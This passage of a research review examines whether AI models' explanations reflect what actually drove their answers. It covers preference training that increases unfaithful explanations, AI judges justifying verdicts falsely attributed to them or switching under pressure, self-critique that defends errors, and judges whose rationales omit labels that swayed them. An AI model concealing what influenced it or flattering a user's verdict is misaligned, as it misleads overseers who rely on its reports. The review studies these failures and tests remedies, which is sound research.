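They also trained models on the preferences of two reward models, one larger than the other. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the reply that the reward model ranked highest more likely and the lowest-ranked one less likely. With the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to 33.9% on algebra and from 14.1% to 25.0% on pronouns, judging by the majority of 16 samples. With the smaller one, it rose by a similar amount on algebra but fell to 9.8% on pronouns. Preference training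 therefore made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four cases, but the result depended on what the reward model favored.

### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

To reduce this problem, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model some information about how the model had reached its answer. They reran each prompt without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the end of the original reply, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model then scored the reply with this sentence attached.

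Two rules for when to add the warning were tested. The broad rule adds it whenever the answer changes. The narrow rule adds it only when the answer changes away from the one the cue favored. When the best of 16 replies was chosen, the narrow rule removed 41% of the advantage that the solution gave on algebra and 71% of the extra stereotyping on pronouns, compared with only 9% and 32% for the broad rule. Adding the warning to every reply had almost no effect, so it worked because it was selective.

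The results after training were uneven. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations with the larger reward model.

| | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained without warnings | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Trained with the broad rule | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| Trained with the narrow rule | 32.5% | 11.7% |

When the reward model chose the best of 16 replies, the warnings made models use the cue less but had little effect on how often they acknowledged using it. With the narrow rule, the acknowledgment rate was 1.8% on algebra and 29.0% on pronouns, almost the same as without warnings. This makes sense, because a reply gets the same warning whether or not it acknowledges using the cue. The warnings are suitable for stopping a model from using a forbidden solution, but they don't reward it for disclosing influences it can't avoid.

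The method takes little extra computation because developers only sample additional replies and don't retrain the reward model. Knowing what to remove from the prompt is harder. To use the narrow rule, developers must also know which answer the cue favors. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and rewrite the relevant parts of a prompt, but note that this would be difficult for subtle cues. When they tested the trained algebra models on questions about software, the gains were small and inconsistent.

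*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding faithful explanations more directly. The method changes parts of the input to find out which ones influence the model's decision, then rewards explanations that mention those parts and leave out the others. This would reward a model for disclosing that it used a cue. But the correct explanation depends on the model's own decisions, which change during training, so developers can't prepare correct explanations in advance.

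Leaving explanations unrated may not solve the problem. Howe and Carroll rewarded some models for recommending one kind of option, such as waiting for a larger payoff. These models' motivated reasoning about opposing principles still grew during training, as it did in all five settings.

### Annotators who explain the reply they rejected

Human raters in RLHF have a similar weakness. Wu adapted the choice-blindness experiment with photographs to AI replies, asking 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply the worker had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it.

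People pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. For example, one person chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and picked the one that mentioned an association with Venus over one that said Lucifer is a planet. When the page presented the planet explanation as their choice, they praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

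AI raters sorted the 200 justifications by which reply they described:

| What the justification was based on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped-in reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |
| The person pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected reply. Of the 111 written without an objection and specific enough to trace, 62% matched the reply the person had originally chosen. Many people apparently remembered something about the reply they had picked, even though they didn't object to the wrong one.

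People can also notice a swap without objecting. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of the participants, and nine who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. Some people may have suspected a technical error and carried on.

We can't infer from this study how often professional annotators would miss a swap. The replies were short, and the page where people justified their choice hid the reply they had originally chosen, while many annotation tools keep both replies in view. People may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As with the photographs, the experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has swapped anything.

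### AI judges told that they chose the other reply

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. Wu then calmly but falsely told each model that it had preferred the other reply, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

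In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first picked Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told the model that it had preferred Response A, it praised A as focused and clear and called part of B confusing. The responses hadn't changed, so the model must have fitted at least one of these explanations to its verdict.

The models were much less steady under pressure. When Wu correctly stated which reply a model had chosen but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. Switching isn't always a mistake, since another person's opinion is evidence about which reply people prefer, and many of the pairs were close. But a judge that switches this readily will often write reasons for the user's verdict.

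In a further test, the models first gave their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account of its choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Its original choice was still visible in the conversation, so it could have noticed the contradiction. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still caught almost every mistake and one improved. Wu concludes that some models had caught the mistake by matching it against the text of their earlier reasons, not by monitoring their own preferences.

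This makes it risky to collect an AI judge's verdict first and ask for its reasons in a separate message. If that message names the wrong verdict, some models will justify it. An auditor could test for this by occasionally misreporting a judge's verdict and checking whether the judge objects.

### Annotators' reasons as training data

Developers might train a model on annotators' written reasons, for instance to teach a generative reward model to explain its verdicts. Wu's results suggest that some of these reasons would describe whichever reply was on the screen and many would be too vague to be useful. A model trained on them could learn to praise the selected reply without learning why people selected it. Developers could not easily filter out the bad examples, because justifications for swapped replies were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. Nobody has yet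 trained a model on such data to measure the effect.

Wu recommends asking annotators to state what they are looking for before they choose. Research on accountability gives some support to this, since people tend to defend judgments they have already committed to. Developers could also keep both replies visible and occasionally swap the chosen reply with the rejected one, to find annotators who will justify a choice they didn't make. A stated reason would be more credible if it predicted how the annotator responds when the reply changes. For example, an annotator who says they chose a reply for its list of steps should like it less without the list.

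The swaps in Wu's experiment came after people had chosen, so they could not have changed the preference labels. Wu separately tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of them before training two small reward models. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse replies halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Developers who check only accuracy could miss this damage, though the experiment doesn't show that real annotators make mistakes at these rates.

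## When a model criticizes its own answer, does it test the answer or defend it?

Models often approve their own wrong answers, but there is little evidence that they do so because the answers are their own. More often, whatever caused the mistake also seems to keep the model from detecting it. Models also abandon many right answers when they review them, instead of defending them.

### The critique-and-revise loop and its two failures

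In the usual form of self-critique, a model answers a question, is prompted to find problems with its answer, and is then prompted again to write a revised answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no feedback from an outside source, such as a calculator or a person, on whether its first answer was right.

The loop can approve a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and self-critique leads it to fix 20% of its wrong answers and abandon 10% of its right ones. It gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 points and loses 0.7 × 0.1 = 7, so its accuracy falls to 69%. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers fixed and *g* the share of right answers abandoned, self-critique helps only when

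(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *g*.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concluded that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Accuracy dropped on every benchmark in that study, according to the summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes later criticism that some reported successes at self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers. A model that revises only answers known to be wrong can't lower its accuracy, because it never abandons a right one.

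Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, counted both failures on textbook problems in materials science. They tested five models without a thinking mode, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Self-critique made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell in four of the five models. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the critique had reported a fault that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it 56.1% of the time and switched to a different wrong answer 28.1% of the time.

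Stav and colleagues found better results with five mostly newer models. The table shows rates calculated from their figures for two of those models on three tasks. The first task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The second is the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and the third is a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

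| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers abandoned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 74% | 0% | 76% → 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 20% | 38% | 35% → 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 12% | 77% | 11% → 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 68% | 1% | 79% → 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 11% | 8% | 39% → 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam | 17% | 63% | 14% → 20% |

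On the expert exam, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it had few right answers to begin with. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will get most of them wrong. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the critique separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Signs that models go easy on their own errors

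*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ 32B flawed solutions to logic puzzles and asked it to judge whether the reasoning was sound. It flagged 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions but only 17.3% of its own. It ran out of tokens slightly more often when judging its own solutions (14.9% against 10.6%), which explains little of the gap. The paper attributes the difference to a strong "self-confirmation bias".

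But the two sets of errors came from different puzzles. QwQ had failed every puzzle in the first set, whereas it could presumably solve some of the puzzles R1 had failed. Suppose it could solve half of those, and that it flags 17.3% of flawed solutions to puzzles it can't solve, whichever model wrote the solution. If it also flagged 71% of flawed solutions to puzzles it can solve, it would flag 44.1% of R1's flawed solutions overall. That would produce the whole gap without any bias toward its own work.

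Another of their results suggests that this kind of selection matters. When they asked QwQ to recheck flawed R1 solutions it had already approved, it reversed its verdict only 4.4% of the time, though about half of the attempts ran out of tokens. QwQ hadn't written these solutions, so they resembled its own errors only in that it had already missed the flaw once.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) avoided this problem by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. When the user's message adds that the answer is 3, the model objects and gives the right answer. When Tsui starts the model's own reply with "The answer is 3" and lets it continue, the model stops without correcting the error. Other tests used mistakes in longer mathematical solutions.

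Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in recovery rate when an error is in the model's own reply instead of a user's message, was 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot recovers from 60% of errors in a user's message, it would recover from only 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Ignorance can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both cases. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies.

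However, this experiment measures whether a model interrupts itself to correct a mistake without being asked for a critique, and Tsui had written or selected the mistakes in advance. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The errors they caught are ones they could have corrected in their own answers but didn't. They missed the rest even when the errors appeared to be the user's.

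Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made a fairer comparison using real errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation that did not reveal which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. This estimate adjusts for some models being more lenient judges and some writing more plausible wrong answers. At these odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

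Jin and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to find out whether the models favored their own errors in particular or their own answers in general. The models favored their own answers, both right and wrong. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference varied widely between models. The preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers in Gemma 4 and 7 points weaker in Phi-4, each with a margin of error of about 14 points.

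A model can favor its own answers without being attached to them. If it checks an answer by solving the problem again and approves whatever matches, it will approve more of its own answers, whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this by hiding the wrong answer and asking the model the question again. In 79.0% of cases, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

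### Choosing tests that cannot refute a guess

A model can also protect a conclusion by the way it looks for evidence. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied this with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised to measure confirmation bias in people. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers in increasing order", but the rule is any increasing numbers. Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which is consistent with the guess. Testing 3, 5, 9 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess because these numbers are odd.

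Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models up to 45 tests per game, and the models mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode tested about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fit it, and found the rule in 41% of games. When the researchers told it to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect, it tested about one contradicting triple for every two that fit, and its success rate rose to 61%.

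Testing triples that fit a guess can disprove it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. The strategy failed here because most of the rules were broad. A habit of testing positive examples is enough to explain the models' choice of tests, though its effect on the search resembles that of motivated reasoning. The models had no stake in any particular rule.

The researchers also trained models on transcripts produced with the "opposites" instruction, then removed the instruction. The trained models did better at the number task and a different task with objects. They also did better at competition mathematics when given up to five more attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, up from 33% before training. The gains for a 32-billion-parameter model were not statistically significant. But the researchers told the models each time that their answer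 was wrong, so the training may have taught them to try another approach without teaching them to recognize when they need one.

### Models that accept corrections and give up right answers

If models defend their own work, they should resist good corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix the error without breaking anything else. They then asked the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and asked a different model the same question in a new conversation.

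Across 85 drafts, four mid-range models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rejected 15.3% of good edits to their own drafts, while outsiders rejected 20.4%. This difference could be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points, and the outsiders' rejection rate ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on the group of drafts. Because every edit was good, the result also can't show whether the models evaluated the edits or would have accepted almost anything.

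Guey and Bougault report that in 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected an edit, it pointed to a flaw in the edit rather than just stating a preference for the original. They take this as a sign that authors were catching flaws. But a model defending its draft might also have cited a flaw, so the stated reason alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had AI judges choose between two answers under conditions meant to bias them, such as invented citations added to the wrong answer. The judges then criticized their verdicts and decided again. In one check, Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the earlier verdict was its own or that it came from another model, and changed nothing else. Across seven kinds of bias, the label changed its final accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

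This is good evidence that the label alone matters little when a judge is looking for bias, though it comes from one model. The critic saw the earlier verdict but not the reasons for it, so it had no argument of its own to defend. Some judges in Wu's experiment justified a verdict that Wu had falsely attributed to them, but Wu had asked them to elaborate on it, not to criticize it.

A model that defended its conclusions should also keep its correct answers when someone argues against them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, often didn't. The models answered 327 questions and then read arguments against their answers from 17 challengers. One challenger was the model's own critique, and the rest were mostly other models.

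| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the challenger was wrong | 53.3% | 25.1% |
| Reached the right answer when only the challenger was right | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| The same two figures after training | 88.9% and 53.3% | 89.5% and 55.4% |

If a model switched equally often whether its answer or the challenge was right, its figures would add up to about 100%. The totals were 137% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma, so Gemma in particular barely distinguished good challenges from bad ones.

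In training, each model answered a question, argued against its answer in a separate context, judged whether that argument was right, and answered again. The reward favored right answers and right judgments, and penalized giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid challenge. Afterward, the totals were 142% and 145%. Qwen therefore improved mostly by keeping its answer more often, while Gemma became much better at judging when to keep its answer. On nine other benchmarks, where the models had to argue against themselves before answering, training raised average accuracy from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma.

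The prompt in this experiment told the model to dispute its answer even where it seemed correct. The critique was therefore a conclusion-first justification, since the model had to argue that the answer was wrong. Asking a model to find problems can have a similar effect, which may be why so many of the critiques that Zhang and colleagues studied found faults in correct answers.

### Attachment, shared blind spots or text already in context

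There are three main explanations for why a model might approve its own error:

- **Attachment to authorship:** the model judges an answer more leniently because it identifies the answer as its own.
- **Shared blind spots:** the model lacks the knowledge or skill to see the error, which is also why it made the error.
- **Text already in context:** the model tends to continue in line with what its reply already contains, whoever actually wrote it.

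These predict different results when researchers change the label, the error or the position of the text.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Whether the label said the verdict was the model's own | Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points | Attachment has little effect |
| Guey and Bougault | Whether the author or an outsider judged an edit | No detectable difference | Neither attachment nor context has a large effect on accepting a ready-made fix |
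| Tsui | Whether the same error was in the model's reply or the user's message | 64.5% blind spot | Context or attachment matters, since the error is the same |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the error was the model's own, with the author hidden | Models accepted their own errors more often | Shared blind spots, unless models recognized their own style |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the model could see its earlier answer | It made a matching error 79.0% of the time without seeing it | Shared blind spots |
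| Halder and colleagues | Whether the flawed solution was the model's own, using different puzzles | 17.3% flagged against 44.1% | Does not separate the explanations |

Tsui's main comparison can't separate the effect of attachment to an answer from the effect of context, because moving the error into the model's reply changes both its apparent author and its position. In a second experiment, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the error was still in the model's own reply. Attachment doesn't clearly explain why one word would have such a large effect. The result is easier to explain if the model rarely starts a correction by itself but can finish one.

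The training data fits this explanation. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets used to train models to follow instructions. The typical example in the ordinary datasets had none, but two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,300 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

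An error's position also affects the model's activations. Tsui compared a model's activations when the same error was in its own reply and in the user's message, then used the difference to shift them toward the user-message case. This generally led Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to correct more errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so the two interventions seem to work differently.

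Shared blind spots best explain why models fail to correct errors they made themselves, since a model often repeats such an error even when it can't see its earlier answer. When models without reasoning training fail to correct planted errors, context explains more of the failure. Attachment has the least support, though the few direct tests of it cover narrow tasks.

### When self-critique helps

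Self-critique works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the logical-formula task, finding values that satisfy the whole formula can take a long search, but a model can check proposed values by substituting them into each part. Self-critique removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task, averaged over the five models. Stav and colleagues also had two AI judges rate the BBEH tasks on how easy their answers were to verify and how much reasoning they required. Self-critique tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54).

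Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly as much knowledge as writing it. Self-critique lowered accuracy in four of the five models, while letting the models run Python code for their calculations raised it in four.

A specific test can help when asking the model to check again does not. Jin and colleagues developed a procedure in which the model first answers the question again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers disagree, the model writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them. It answers that question in a new context without seeing either answer, then decides which answer the observation supports.

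With the new procedure, models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with about 73% under ordinary self-checking on the same tests. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, rose from about 56% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. When Jin and colleagues used ordinary self-checking as feedback over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the new procedure, it ended at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but didn't correct many errors overall.

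Yin and colleagues found that self-critique improved AI judges in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, but warning the judge in advance worked better for answers with invented citations. A warning corrected 62 of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, while self-critique corrected 28. The critiques typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased. This is one of the clearest cases here of a critique defending a verdict. The advantage of warning in advance resembles the finding that people judge more carefully when they are told, before seeing the evidence, that they will be held accountable.

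The more accurate a model is, the more selective its critiques must be to raise its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time improves only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 84% on the multiple-choice BBEH questions. It fixed 25% of its wrong answers and abandoned 3.5% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

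## Do the rationales of reward models and AI judges explain their verdicts?

These rationales often don't explain the verdicts. An irrelevant label can change an AI judge's verdict without appearing in its rationale, and a judge can pick the better of two replies for reasons that have little to do with why that reply is better. Training a judge to give sounder reasons seems to make its verdicts more accurate, but nobody has shown that the improved reasons produce the verdicts.

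### Labels that change verdicts without a mention

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six AI judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The questions came from ELI5, a collection based on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the stories came from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The researchers gave each text a made-up label, such as a date (1950 or 2025) or a description of its author (educated or uneducated). They then swapped the labels within each pair and asked the judges again.

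In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) measured how much more often two AI judges picked the first of two answers when it had the more favorable label. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The 30-point difference means the labels must have decided at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

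The table shows the later results for short stories. The first number in each cell is the shift, in percentage points, toward the text labeled as recent, human-written or educated. The second is the acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950 | Human or AI author | Educated or uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 7, 0% | 19, 3% |
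| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 45, 1.5% | 35, 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5% | 25, 0% | 74, 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 25, 0% | 65, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 11, 0% | 46, 5.5% |

An honest judge would need to mention the label only when it affected the verdict. The largest shift, 74 points, means the education labels decided at least 74 of Qwen's 100 comparisons, so at least 148 of its 200 rationales were for verdicts that depended on a label. Qwen mentioned education in 26 rationales. Even if all 26 were among the 148, it left the label out of at least 82% of the rationales where the label mattered. Claude 3 Haiku left the dates out of all the rationales where they mattered.

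The smallest shifts in the table may be noise. Labels giving the author's gender moved verdicts by up to 6 points, but in no consistent direction across judges.

The acknowledgment rate can also overstate a factor's influence. On the factual questions, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Nisbett and Wilson's students similarly credited the word pairs more often than the pairs had probably affected them.

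Whether a judge's rationale mentions a label that influenced its verdict also depends on the task. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their rationales, and the dates shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the shifts were nearly as large, but only 0% and 5% of the rationales mentioned the dates. This may be because a recent date is a respectable reason to trust a factual answer but not to prefer a story. Kunda's account of human reasoning would predict something similar, because it holds that people look for justifications a neutral observer would accept.

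For the same reason, some labels are more relevant than others. An answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't check an answer could reasonably give weight to an expert. On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points toward answers labeled as from an expert instead of an unknown source. This would be defensible if GPT-4o had acknowledged the label's influence, but its acknowledgment rate was zero.

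The prompt probably kept acknowledgments low in two ways. It had the judges fill in their choice before their reason, and it asked them to explain briefly why the selected response was better. "Because the label says 2025" would be a poor answer to that question. A judge might disclose more if the prompt asked what had affected its choice. The judges were also older models, released in 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

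### Labels that change the explanation

Counting mentions will miss a judge that adapts its reasons to a label without naming it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, therefore compare whole explanations as well as verdicts. They had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** correct labels say whether a language model or an older summarizing program wrote each summary.
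- **Flip:** the same labels, reversed.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with reversed labels, then sees the correct ones and decides again.

They call a judge cue-invariant if the labels affect neither its verdicts nor its explanations:

P(verdict | texts, labels) = P(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, labels] = E[φ(explanation) | texts]

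Here E is an average, and φ is any measurable feature of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. Tapwal and colleagues use cue invariance as a practical substitute for faithfulness, which they can't measure directly. But explanations can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, a judge that always picks the answer with bullet points but gives empathy as its reason is cue-invariant with respect to author labels, even though its explanations are unfaithful. If a judge favors experts and its explanations cite that as the reason, they are faithful but violate the first equation.

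In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both versions of the summary, so there was little difference between them. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B judged 1,000 pairs with three prompts. Each cell gives how often the model picked the first summary, picked the second, and called a tie.

| Prompt | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
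|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 540, 460, 0 | 1000, 0, 0 | 800, 200, 0 |
| Judge by four named criteria | 97, 63, 840 | 680, 105, 215 | 683, 107, 210 |
| Write notes on the evidence, then score | 34, 29, 937 | 39, 36, 925 | 39, 38, 923 |

The second row is the most suggestive of rationalization. The judge compared summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It found no difference 84% of the time without labels, but picked a winner 79% of the time with them. It had to explain that verdict even though people saw no difference in most such pairs.

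But the judges do not seem to have based their verdicts on which summary had which label. If Gemma had preferred whichever summary was labeled "language model", reversing the labels would have reversed its preference. It still preferred the first summary. With the simplest prompt, two other judges picked the first summary 1,000 times out of 1,000 under both labelings. So adding labels changed the verdicts, but these results don't show why it pushed them toward the first summary.

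The reveal-after condition has a similar problem. With the simplest prompt, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts after seeing the corrected labels. Mistral-7B changed 76%, even though it always picked the first summary when shown either set of labels from the start. It may have taken the correction as a hint that its verdict was wrong, as many of Wu's judges did when he told them the other reply was better.

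### Explanations that drift while the verdict holds

To study explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 for identical explanations, about 0.5 for unrelated ones, and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The paper reports drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

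These figures are hard to believe. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. When the researchers padded a summary or made its tone more confident, the drift was between 0.08 and 0.28, which is much more plausible. The researchers also report no measurement of how much an explanation changes after a trivial edit to the prompt. Without that baseline, even a correctly measured drift would not show that the labels meaningfully influenced the reasons.

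A second measure, which is easier to interpret, checks whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the label-favored summary or of the other one. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama's leaned toward the label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges. So some judges seem to adjust their reasons to the label even when it doesn't change their verdict. The reasons may still be true, since a label can draw attention to a feature that the summary really has.

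The padding test shows how judges can turn a cue into a plausible-sounding reason. The researchers added redundant text to one summary. With the criteria prompt, 48–70% of explanations used language that matched the padding, compared with 30–55% for the simplest prompt. The judges also shifted more verdicts toward the padded summary (9–14 points, compared with 4–11). Naming "completeness" as a criterion may have let them count length as a merit. A developer who adds criteria to make a judge more rigorous could therefore get more biased verdicts with better-sounding explanations.

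### Fixing the evidence before scoring

The third row of the table uses a method that Tapwal and colleagues call "proof before preference". The judge first writes notes on each summary for each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and may not state a preference. It cannot change the notes afterward. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals determine the verdict.

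With this method, labels barely changed any of the five judges' verdicts. The judges changed 5–22% of their verdicts after seeing corrected labels, and padding one summary moved at most 2% of verdicts toward it. Only 15–26% of explanations echoed the padding.

However, the judges called 82–94% of the pairs ties. That was usually the right answer here, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have passed all of these tests, so the experiment also needed pairs with a clear winner. When the researchers compared language-model summaries with those of older programs, the judges almost always preferred the language model's. But the researchers don't report this comparison separately for proof before preference, so we don't know how often that method misses a real difference.

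It is also unclear why the method works. It prevents a judge from writing its verdict first and then looking for evidence, but a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything. The published prompt for the notes showed the labels, so they could have influenced which passages the judge quoted. If they did, the notes would be biased but fixed, and the final explanation would describe them accurately. Hiding the labels would remove their influence, but developers can't hide a summary's length or tone from a judge that has to read it.

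### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A judge can also choose correctly and give a bad reason, with no misleading cue in the prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human annotators. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two replies and explain their preferences. GPT-5 broke these explanations into separate points and removed vague ones such as "better overall", which left three to seven points per comparison. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another model matches the two lists, giving each match a score from 0 to 1, and may use each reason only once. The judge's score, called rationale consistency, is

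average over comparisons of (total of the match scores / number of human reasons).

In one comparison, a user asked for ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred Response B and made four points:

1. Response A never names the product.
2. Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
3. Response A goes over 100 characters.
4. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

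OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked B. o3 made three of the four points, missing only the one about hashtags, so it scored 75%. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labeled options and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". It scored 0 because it had not checked whether either response met the limit.

The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 40%. o3-mini's consistency was almost half of o3's, although the two were about equally accurate at predicting which reply people preferred. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, with similar accuracy.

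Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, and nothing in this experiment suggests that. A judge that openly gives credit for emoji may be reporting its real reasons, in which case its rationale is faithful even though its reasoning is unsound.

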